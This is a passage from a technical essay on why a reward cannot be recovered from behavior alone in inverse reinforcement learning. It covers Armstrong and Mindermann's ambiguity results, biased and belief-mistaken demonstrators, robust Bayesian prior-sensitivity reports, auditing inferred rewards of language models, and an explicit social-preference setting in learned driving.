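Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward with values between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person does in every state, so further observation can't help.

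If the planner can be anything, every reward fits every policy π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

This ambiguity is worse than the one inside an equivalence class because it can do harm even when the environment stays the same. In the two rooms, a demonstrator who maximizes the room reward behaves exactly like one who minimizes its negative. But an agent that maximizes the negative goes to room 1, even with the original wiring. Watching the demonstrator after the rewiring doesn't help, since both explanations still predict the same behavior.

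An agent that knows nothing about the reward can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

where Reg is the regret. A short argument shows why. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose that policy π′ has it under reward R. The regret of π under R is the distance from its return up to the best return. Its regret under −R is at least the distance from its return down to that of π′. These distances add up to M, so one of them is at least M/2. In the two rooms M is 4, so every policy has a regret of at least 2 under some reward.

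*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result about using records of a person's life to choose one action. If two possible worlds produce the same records but require different actions, any procedure that uses only the records has an error rate of at least one half in one of them, no matter how many records there are.

### Three short explanations with the wrong reward

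Theorems like these assume nothing about the problem, and a preference for simplicity usually gets around them, so Armstrong and Mindermann add one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given language that outputs a description of an object. This measure is far more general than counting nonzero rewards or changes of goal. They then give three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π.

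| Pair | Planner | Reward | Agent that maximizes this reward in the original rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs π for every reward | 0 everywhere | Has no preference |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Copies the demonstrator |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Ends up in room 1 |

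The greedy pair's reward is the imitation reward with a different scale and an added constant.

To show that the three degenerate pairs are short, Armstrong and Mindermann start from the shortest planner-reward pair that fits the behavior. One brief instruction applies its planner to its reward, which gives the policy π, and another turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. If such instructions add only a few bits, the degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair.

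Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward and then plans as p does. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behavior as (p, R) and takes about as much text to describe, so we also can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its opposite.

Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that the basic instructions are short, but they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

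To complete the argument, they also need the intended pair, the account of a person's wants and biases that people would judge reasonable, to be clearly longer than the shortest one. They argue for this informally. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of this bias has to include its exact strength and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. People have also thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

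| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| Every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The three degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair | Proved for languages in which the basic instructions are short |
| A pair and its sign-reversed version are about equally long | Proved for the same languages |
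| The degenerate pairs still do well if running time counts | Proof only sketched |
| The intended pair is clearly longer than the shortest pair | Conjecture |

A pair that is "almost as short" as another can still be much less probable. If a prior halves the probability of a pair for each extra bit, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less probable. In a review published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer raised the related problem that the submitted draft gave no upper limit on the constant that defines "close". The reviewer also found the assumption about the intended pair poorly justified, but accepted that assumption after reading the reply.

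Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair is slower because its planner has to run the policy once for every possible action, but a planner that can read the reward's program could skip this work. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could get around this by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

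### Whether the argument proves too much

A critic can apply the same steps to physics, with laws and initial conditions in place of a planner and a reward. The laws and initial conditions together produce the history of the universe. Degenerate pairs exist here too. The initial conditions could list everything that happens while the laws do nothing, or the laws could contain the list while the initial conditions are empty. Both pairs are almost as short as the shortest one, for the same reason as before. Yet many people trust simplicity to find the real laws, given enough data.

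The critic can also attack the conjecture directly by arguing that the intended pair may be the shortest way to generate the person's behavior. Each degenerate pair has to include the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy would then be the intended planner applied to the intended reward. A search that tried programs in order of length would find the intended pair first. None of the proved results rules this out. The intended pair is certainly complex, but so is human behavior, and the conjecture depends on which takes the longer program.

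The best answer to this builds on a point Armstrong and Mindermann make about information. The intended pair determines how far each of the person's choices falls short of what the person wants. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, since the first two imply no mistakes and the third implies the same mistake at every step. A program for the intended pair must therefore be long enough to produce both the behavior and the size of each mistake. It will be longer than the shortest program for the behavior alone, unless some short program can compute the mistakes from the behavior, and nobody has found such a program.

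That last observation is weak evidence. If the critic is right, a short program of this kind does exist. It runs all programs of the right length side by side until one outputs the person's complete behavior, then splits that program into its planner and its reward. This program would be infeasible to run, so we wouldn't expect anyone to have used it.

The comparison with physics has a more serious weakness. A physicist who wants predictions uses the laws and initial conditions together, so a wrong split between them does no harm. An engineer who could predict a person perfectly would still have to work out the person's reward function, because she needs it on its own for an agent to pursue.

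Physicists can watch the same laws act on many different conditions, including conditions they create in experiments, whereas the engineer has only one planner applied to one reward, and she never sees the reward. The two cases differ in this way, although a critic can say they are alike because physicists also need to separate laws from conditions to work out what would have happened under other conditions. There may also be no planner and reward to find. The shortest program for a human brain could have many parts, and someone would have to decide which of them an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

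Reversing the signs causes trouble even if the critic is right about the intended pair. If changing both signs adds five bits, the prior that halves with each bit gives the opposite reward about a 3 percent chance against the intended one, and observing more behavior would not lower it. In a language with a shorter command for finding a minimum than a maximum, the opposite reward could even be more probable than the intended one.

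People's statements about what they want are evidence about their reward only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. Someone who says "I should be exercising instead of watching television" doesn't seem to have an empty reward, but speech is also behavior, and the indifferent planner can output those words too.

The dispute therefore depends on the conjecture, which neither side has settled. A critic only has to believe that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't shown that simplicity fails, not that it finds what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, rather than claiming that learning preferences is hopeless. They note that people must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is making a mistake. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026),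 in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cite their paper for the claim that behavior alone doesn't reveal preferences. That claim needs only the first theorem, so it holds whoever is right about simplicity.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

IRL methods make a normative assumption when they treat the demonstrator as optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Economists often make a stronger one. Rawat and Rust explain that dynamic discrete choice models treat people's seemingly random choices as optimal responses to things the researcher can't observe.

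Assuming the wrong bias can lead a program to infer a badly wrong reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A program that attributes this to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

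They tested whether a program can learn the planner from data instead. A neural network took a map and a reward as input and produced a policy, on the assumption that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every map. This assumption doesn't exclude a demonstrator who minimizes the opposite reward, so they added one of two others:

- The program knows the demonstrator's true reward on some of the maps. It learns the planner there and uses it to infer the other rewards.
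- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner, and then adjusts its planner and the rewards together.

The 12 simulated demonstrators moved around grids of 14 by 14 cells. One was optimal, and five had a bias such as planning only a few steps ahead or being overconfident about where a move would lead. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each demonstrator produced 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent obtained by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all the demonstrators.

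| How the program modeled the planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from maps with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, without that start | 2.6% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Near-exact optimal planning, without a network | 71.9% |

The method that learned a planner without either extra assumption inferred almost useless rewards, yet it predicted behavior best. When the demonstrator was optimal, this method correctly predicted 72 percent of actions on maps with the walls moved, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner.

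Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors of a neural planner outweigh the benefit of learning biases. In their tests, which used simulated demonstrators rather than real people, planning without a network obtained 98 percent of the maximum reward when the demonstrator was optimal, compared with 87 to 89 percent for the two successful learned planners. It also did better than both on every biased demonstrator without noise. But it obtained less than 10 percent on two of the noisy demonstrators, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was well below theirs. The results support the conclusion for consistent demonstrators, but not for noisy ones.

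Assuming near-rationality rules out the minimizing demonstrator in the two rooms, but it doesn't distinguish the room reward from the imitation reward, because a fully rational demonstrator could have either. Shah and colleagues avoided that choice by considering only rewards that depend on the state alone.

Some human biases make a reward easier to infer if the engineer knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie beyond a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the engineer can tell which one it is.

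An engineer can also assume a specific limit on rationality and test whether behavior fits it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers people who maximize a reward minus the cost of paying attention. It derives a set of linear inequalities that hold exactly when a person's actions in several environments fit this description. If they hold, the method returns a set of possible rewards and attention costs, so the engineer still has to choose one or keep them all.

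### Assuming that people understand their environment

A rational person can also act on false beliefs. Suppose the electrician swaps the wires without telling a demonstrator who likes room 2. At first she keeps pressing "switch" in room 1, which now keeps her there, and "stay" in room 2, which now takes her to room 1. An engineer who assumes that she knows the new wiring, and that her reward depends only on the room, will conclude that she prefers room 1.

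Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs together. They maximize the average of

log π̂(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s, a)

over the observed steps. P̂ contains the inferred beliefs about what actions do, and π̂ is the best policy for the inferred reward under those beliefs, with the usual bonus for randomness. The second term acts as a prior that the demonstrator's beliefs are accurate, and a larger λ makes it stronger. Without it, the method can't tell a demonstrator who values a place highly from one who is too optimistic about getting there. Wei and colleagues write that the prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent".

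They show its effect in a 5-by-5 grid where the demonstrator walks to one corner. They express the reward as probabilities over the cells, and the true reward gives the corner a probability of 1. With λ = 0.001, the inferred reward gave the corner only 0.21, and the inferred beliefs included many impossible diagonal moves towards it. With λ = 0.5 or 10, the corner received just over 0.4 and such moves were rarer. The prior helped, but more than half of the probability still went to other cells.

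Their two algorithms, using ten expert demonstrations each, did better than earlier methods in six of nine settings on simulated walking and running robots. That test measured how well the learned policies performed, not whether the rewards were right. The experts in both experiments had no false beliefs, so a prior that favors accurate beliefs suited them. Wei and colleagues leave biased demonstrators to future work. A strong prior of this kind would favor the wrong explanation for the demonstrator whom nobody told about the new wiring.

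## Whether safety can rest on a choice the data cannot check

An engineer who chooses among rewards always relies on something that the demonstrator's behavior can't confirm, such as a prior, a list of features or an assumption that people know what their controls do. That is tolerable when a mistake only slightly reduces accuracy, but less so when the reward will guide an agent that could hurt someone. Supporters of relying on such choices argue that the engineer has no alternative and can choose well, while critics object that an assumption nothing will ever correct is a bad foundation for safety.

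### Arguments for relying on the choice

Supporters point out that all inference from finite data needs assumptions. A doctor who prescribes a newly tested drug, for example, assumes that her patients resemble the people in the trial, but she will notice if her patients respond differently. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide a prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data can't. An observer's guess about how often the two-room demonstrator slips belongs to the revisable part. Her guess about whether the demonstrator likes room 2 or the routine belongs to the part that data can't revise, and the general need for assumptions doesn't make that guess any safer.

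Supporters also say that others can criticize a stated prior, but this is an advantage only if critics can see what the prior leads to. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer the objectives of language models with independent Gaussian priors centered on zero, which they describe as treating no feature as more important than another. In the two-room example, such a prior with a standard deviation of 1 gave a 63 percent probability to staying in room 1 after the rewiring. Few critics would object to the prior before seeing that result.

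Another argument is that the ambiguity doesn't matter for many uses, such as controlling an agent under the old wiring. The engineer then has to assume that the wiring won't change, but she can check this by having the agent stop and call her as soon as a button leads somewhere new.

Human preferences have structure that a good prior can capture. Bonhomme (2019), in *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"*, points out that economists add prior information to some models because the data alone may provide too little information. People usually press buttons to get somewhere, but a security guard on a fixed patrol or a nurse working through a checklist may care about the procedure itself. A prior that is right about 95 percent of people is wrong about one in 20, and their behavior in the original environment won't show which ones.

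### Arguments against

The critics' best-supported premise is that more data of the same kind never corrects the choice between equivalent rewards, because those rewards make the data equally likely. This premise doesn't settle whether data of another kind would correct it.

They also argue that two systems with the same fit can act in opposite ways, as the room agent and the imitation agent do after the rewiring. This toy example shows only that such a split is possible, and the best-known evidence that it happens in practice comes from ordinary prediction. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The researchers repeatedly trained the same models with arbitrary changes,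 such as a new random seed, that left this performance unchanged. Their stress tests then included comparing performance across subgroups, shifting the test data and modifying single inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in all the applications they tested, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Some models did much better than others on the stress tests, although nothing in the usual evaluation distinguished them. They contrast this with failures that better training on the same data can't fix. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Because the marks help predict the diagnosis in the training data, a model that ignored them would score worse. In an underspecified problem, a model that ignores the misleading feature can score just as well,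 but nothing in the training procedure selects for it.

Reward models can diverge too. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons, and the two still gave higher scores to different values.

Finally, the critics argue that the choice is often a default that nobody recorded. D'Amour and colleagues mention starting weights and step sizes, which engineers choose to make training run smoothly but which can determine how a model behaves in the real world. This is an objection to leaving the choice undocumented, but not to making one, because an engineer can record her defaults and test whether they matter.

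The critics are right that relying on a prior, even a reasonable one, is a gamble when the environment changes, equivalent rewards make different actions optimal, a mistake would be serious, and nobody has evidence beyond the old behavior. But if the same action is optimal under every plausible reward, the engineer doesn't need to know which reward is true. She therefore has to find out how much her decision depends on which reward she assumes.

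### A prior-sensitivity report for the two rooms

Robust Bayesian analysis reports the range of conclusions over a whole class of priors. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for the revisable part and allow every possible prior for the rest. In the terms of IRL, a claim about the reward then has two probabilities:

- The lower probability is the posterior probability of the policies for which every equivalent reward makes the claim true.
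- The upper probability is the posterior probability of the policies for which at least one equivalent reward makes it true.

If the lower probability is 60 percent, anyone who accepts the revisable part must give the claim a probability of at least 60 percent, whatever she believes about the rest. With enough data from the two rooms, only one policy remains, so each probability is either 0 or 1.

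We test the claim that the agent should leave room 1 after the rewiring. This is true when d = v(2) − v(1) exceeds 0.5. The table shows the claim's probability under several priors, and where the agent goes if it plans with the average reward. The Gaussian priors cover all four rewards.

| Prior | Probability that leaving is best | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians, standard deviation 0.5 | 25% | Room 1 |
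| Independent Gaussians, standard deviation 1 | 37% | Room 1 |
| Gaussians, standard deviation 1, correlation 0.8 between the buttons in a room | 60% | Room 2 |
| Any prior on state-only rewards | 100% | Room 2 |
| Any prior on rewards between −1 and 1 | 0 to 100% | Either |
| Any prior at all | 0 to 100% | Either |

An engineer who reported only the second row would give the impression that the evidence leans towards staying. Giacomini and Kitagawa measure how much of such an impression comes from the prior with

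1 − (width of the ordinary credible interval) / (width of the robust one)

The second row's 90 percent interval for d runs from about −1.3 to 1.7. The robust interval is infinitely wide, so the measure equals 1, which means the prior supplies all the apparent information about d.

Economists have found similar problems in real data. Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of how interest rate changes affect the economy, under several common sets of assumptions. Every 90 percent robust interval they report includes zero. When they assumed only the direction of certain effects, the ordinary Bayesian results depended largely on the unrevisable prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have exposed the same problem in other applications of such models.

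A range of 0 to 100 percent is correct but doesn't help anyone decide. Bonhomme warns that the worst case over a large class can be uninformative, and Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) object that the class of all priors may include unrealistic ones, such as one that puts all its probability on an extreme scenario. They propose using only priors close to a benchmark, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the benchmark is the second row and the divergence is limited to 0.1, the probability that leaving is best still ranges from 17 to 59 percent, so the best action can depend on which of these similar priors is used.

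A limit based on knowledge of the task can be more useful. For every reward in the equivalence class, the two buttons in a room differ by 0.5 × |1 − d|. If the engineer is sure that this difference is less than 0.25, then d lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and leaving room 1 is best under every prior that respects the limit, so the lower probability rises from 0 to 1. Instead of specifying a full prior, the engineer only has to judge whether the demonstrator cares about which button she presses at least a quarter as much as she would care about a step in room 2 if she had the room reward.

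The limit is still an assumption. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, call the set of priors the key input to the analysis, and the engineer can't infer that set from the old behavior. But a colleague who knows the demonstrator can dispute a figure of 0.25 much more easily than a correlation between Gaussians.

The same analysis can also be used to choose an action. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) looks for the policy with the lowest expected loss under the least favorable prior in the class. In the two-room example, this is the worst-case planning described earlier, and it needs a limit on the rewards for the same reason.

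### Refitting and comparing decisions

Neural networks rarely allow such exact calculations, but an engineer can train several reward functions and test how agents act on them. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments suggest that she should vary an arbitrary training choice, check that the results fit the data equally well, and compare them on cases outside the training data. For reward functions, those cases should include environments in which actions have new effects, and she should compare the agents' decisions rather than the rewards.

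In the two rooms, about 37 percent of random starts sent the agent to room 2 after the rewiring. If an engineer trains five reward functions from random starts, there is about an 89 percent chance that at least two of the resulting agents will go to different rooms. If they do, she will know, without access to the true reward, that her training procedure leaves an important decision to chance.

Agreement is harder to interpret. If the network's only input is the room, all five agents will go to room 2, and so will the next 500, even if the demonstrator was following a routine. Changing the seed tests only whether the result depends on the seed. She has to change the inputs to find out whether they matter, and she should vary the priors and architectures too. No set of refits covers every equivalent reward, so agreement across them is weaker than a lower probability of 1.

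D'Amour and colleagues also report some good news: steering a model towards the right behavior on stress tests need not reduce its ordinary performance.

### Evidence that can check the choice

A small experiment can distinguish the room reward from the imitation reward, even if years of ordinary observation can't. Suppose the electrician temporarily wires both buttons in room 2 so that neither moves the demonstrator, and tells her so. If she has the room reward, she has no reason to prefer either button and presses "stay" half the time. If she has the imitation reward and β = 5, she presses it about 92 percent of the time. If she presses "stay" in five of ten trials, the odds of the room reward against the imitation reward rise by a factor of about 580.

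The experiment also tests the other reward functions in the equivalence class. The engineer can work out d from the frequency of "stay", and leaving room 1 after the full rewiring is best exactly when that frequency is below about 78 percent. She can therefore measure the quantity her sensitivity report depends on before any agent has to act under the new wiring.

Corrections provide similar evidence. If a person repeatedly moves the agent out of room 1 after the rewiring, the imitation reward becomes less likely. But the agent has to make the mistake before anyone can correct it, so relying on corrections is more dangerous for a car than for a vacuum cleaner. Asking the demonstrator what she would press under the new wiring avoids that risk, though people don't always predict their own behavior well.

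All this evidence still depends on a behavior model. The figure of 580 depends on the assumptions that β is known and that the demonstrator believes the electrician. No experiment of this kind can rule out a demonstrator who minimizes the opposite reward, and each experiment tests only the changes it includes. An experiment can test the choice between the room reward and the imitation reward, but it always requires some assumptions about how people act on what they want.

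### Auditing the objective of a language model

Bou and colleagues try to make such checks routine for language models. They start with pairs of answers to the same prompt. One comes from an "expert" model that reinforcement learning has made less toxic, and the other from the model before this training. They represent the reward as a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal representation of an answer. If Δφ is the difference in features between the expert's answer and the other one, the probability that the expert's answer is preferred is

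1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ))

where θ contains the weights and α is a fixed scale. Their audit then has three stages:

1. Infer a posterior distribution over the weights instead of a single reward.
2. Process the data in five rounds, using each posterior as the next prior, and check that the distribution narrows and that unusual inputs produce high uncertainty.
3. Train the original model on the average inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true reward.

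With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward inferred in a single round scored the expert's answer higher in 76.0 percent of pairs, and the reward inferred over five rounds did so in 75.2 percent. But when Bou and colleagues trained the model on the first-round reward, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. This is direct evidence that a reward can be accurate on pairs and still be unsafe to optimize. The later rewards were also inferred from more data, however, so more data of the same kind could correct this failure.

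The uncertainty estimates also helped identify answers affected by irrelevant keywords, which the researchers had inserted into some prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an ordinary toxicity score identified these answers with a score of 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.70, and the uncertainty about the reward 0.86 to 0.88.

The narrowing of the posterior, which they treat as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, is weaker evidence than it looks because they approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Suppose polite answers in the data are always shorter, so that politeness and brevity always change together. The data can determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the true posterior variance of their difference stays at 2. With enough data, the approximation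 gives each weight a variance of 0.01, so their difference has a variance of only 0.02. An auditor could then be confident that a model values politeness when it might value only brevity.

The experiments used one type of prior, and Bou and colleagues leave structured priors, such as those that favor few features, to future work. A report on how sensitive the results are to the prior would be a natural addition. The third stage also requires the true reward for comparison. The researchers had it because they had trained the expert themselves, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, but someone auditing a company's model wouldn't. The audit can reveal that an inferred objective is fragile, but passing it doesn't prove that the model has that objective.

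### A recorded choice in driving

*Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Koev, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, makes the choice among reward functions an explicit setting. The training data mix equal numbers of demonstrations from three simulated drivers: one selfish, one considerate and one who cares only about others. On its own, IQ-Learn has no instruction about which driver to follow, and in a small gridworld it learned to stop before the intersection and never cross.

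Koev adds a penalty that pulls the learned reward r towards a target:

average of (r − λ[cos(α) × own progress + sin(α) × effect on neighbors])²

The designer picks a target angle α, where 0° means caring only about the car's own progress and 90° means caring only about its effect on others. λ sets the strength of the pull toward that target. After training, anyone can compute the angle shown by the car's behavior and compare it with the target. The table gives results at a simulated intersection, averaged over five random seeds.

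| Target angle | Collisions | Arrivals | Ran out of time | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% | 0° |
| 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% | 30° |
| 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% | 131° |
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% | Closest to the considerate driver |

Cars trained on the same data behaved very differently at the same intersection, depending on one number the designer chose for the penalty. Their rewards are therefore not equivalent, and the penalty does more than break a tie between equal fits. But the data can't settle this choice either, because recordings of how people drive don't show which drivers a car should imitate.

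Because the choice was recorded, an inspector could discover an error by comparing the target angle with the actual one. The car with a target of 90° missed it by 41° and spent 71 percent of its time standing still. The record also lets people argue about trade-offs. Moving the target from 0° to 45° reduced collisions by six percentage points and arrivals by nine, and Koev expects passengers and regulators to disagree about whether that is worth it. A delivery company might choose 0° to save time, even though other road users would suffer the extra collisions.

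Besides the angle, the designer sets λ, decides where the car counts as affecting others, and assigns the points for progress, yielding and crashes. Koev acknowledges that the social score covers only other vehicles, so a regulator who approved the car because its angle was 45° would not know from that how it treats pedestrians or cyclists.
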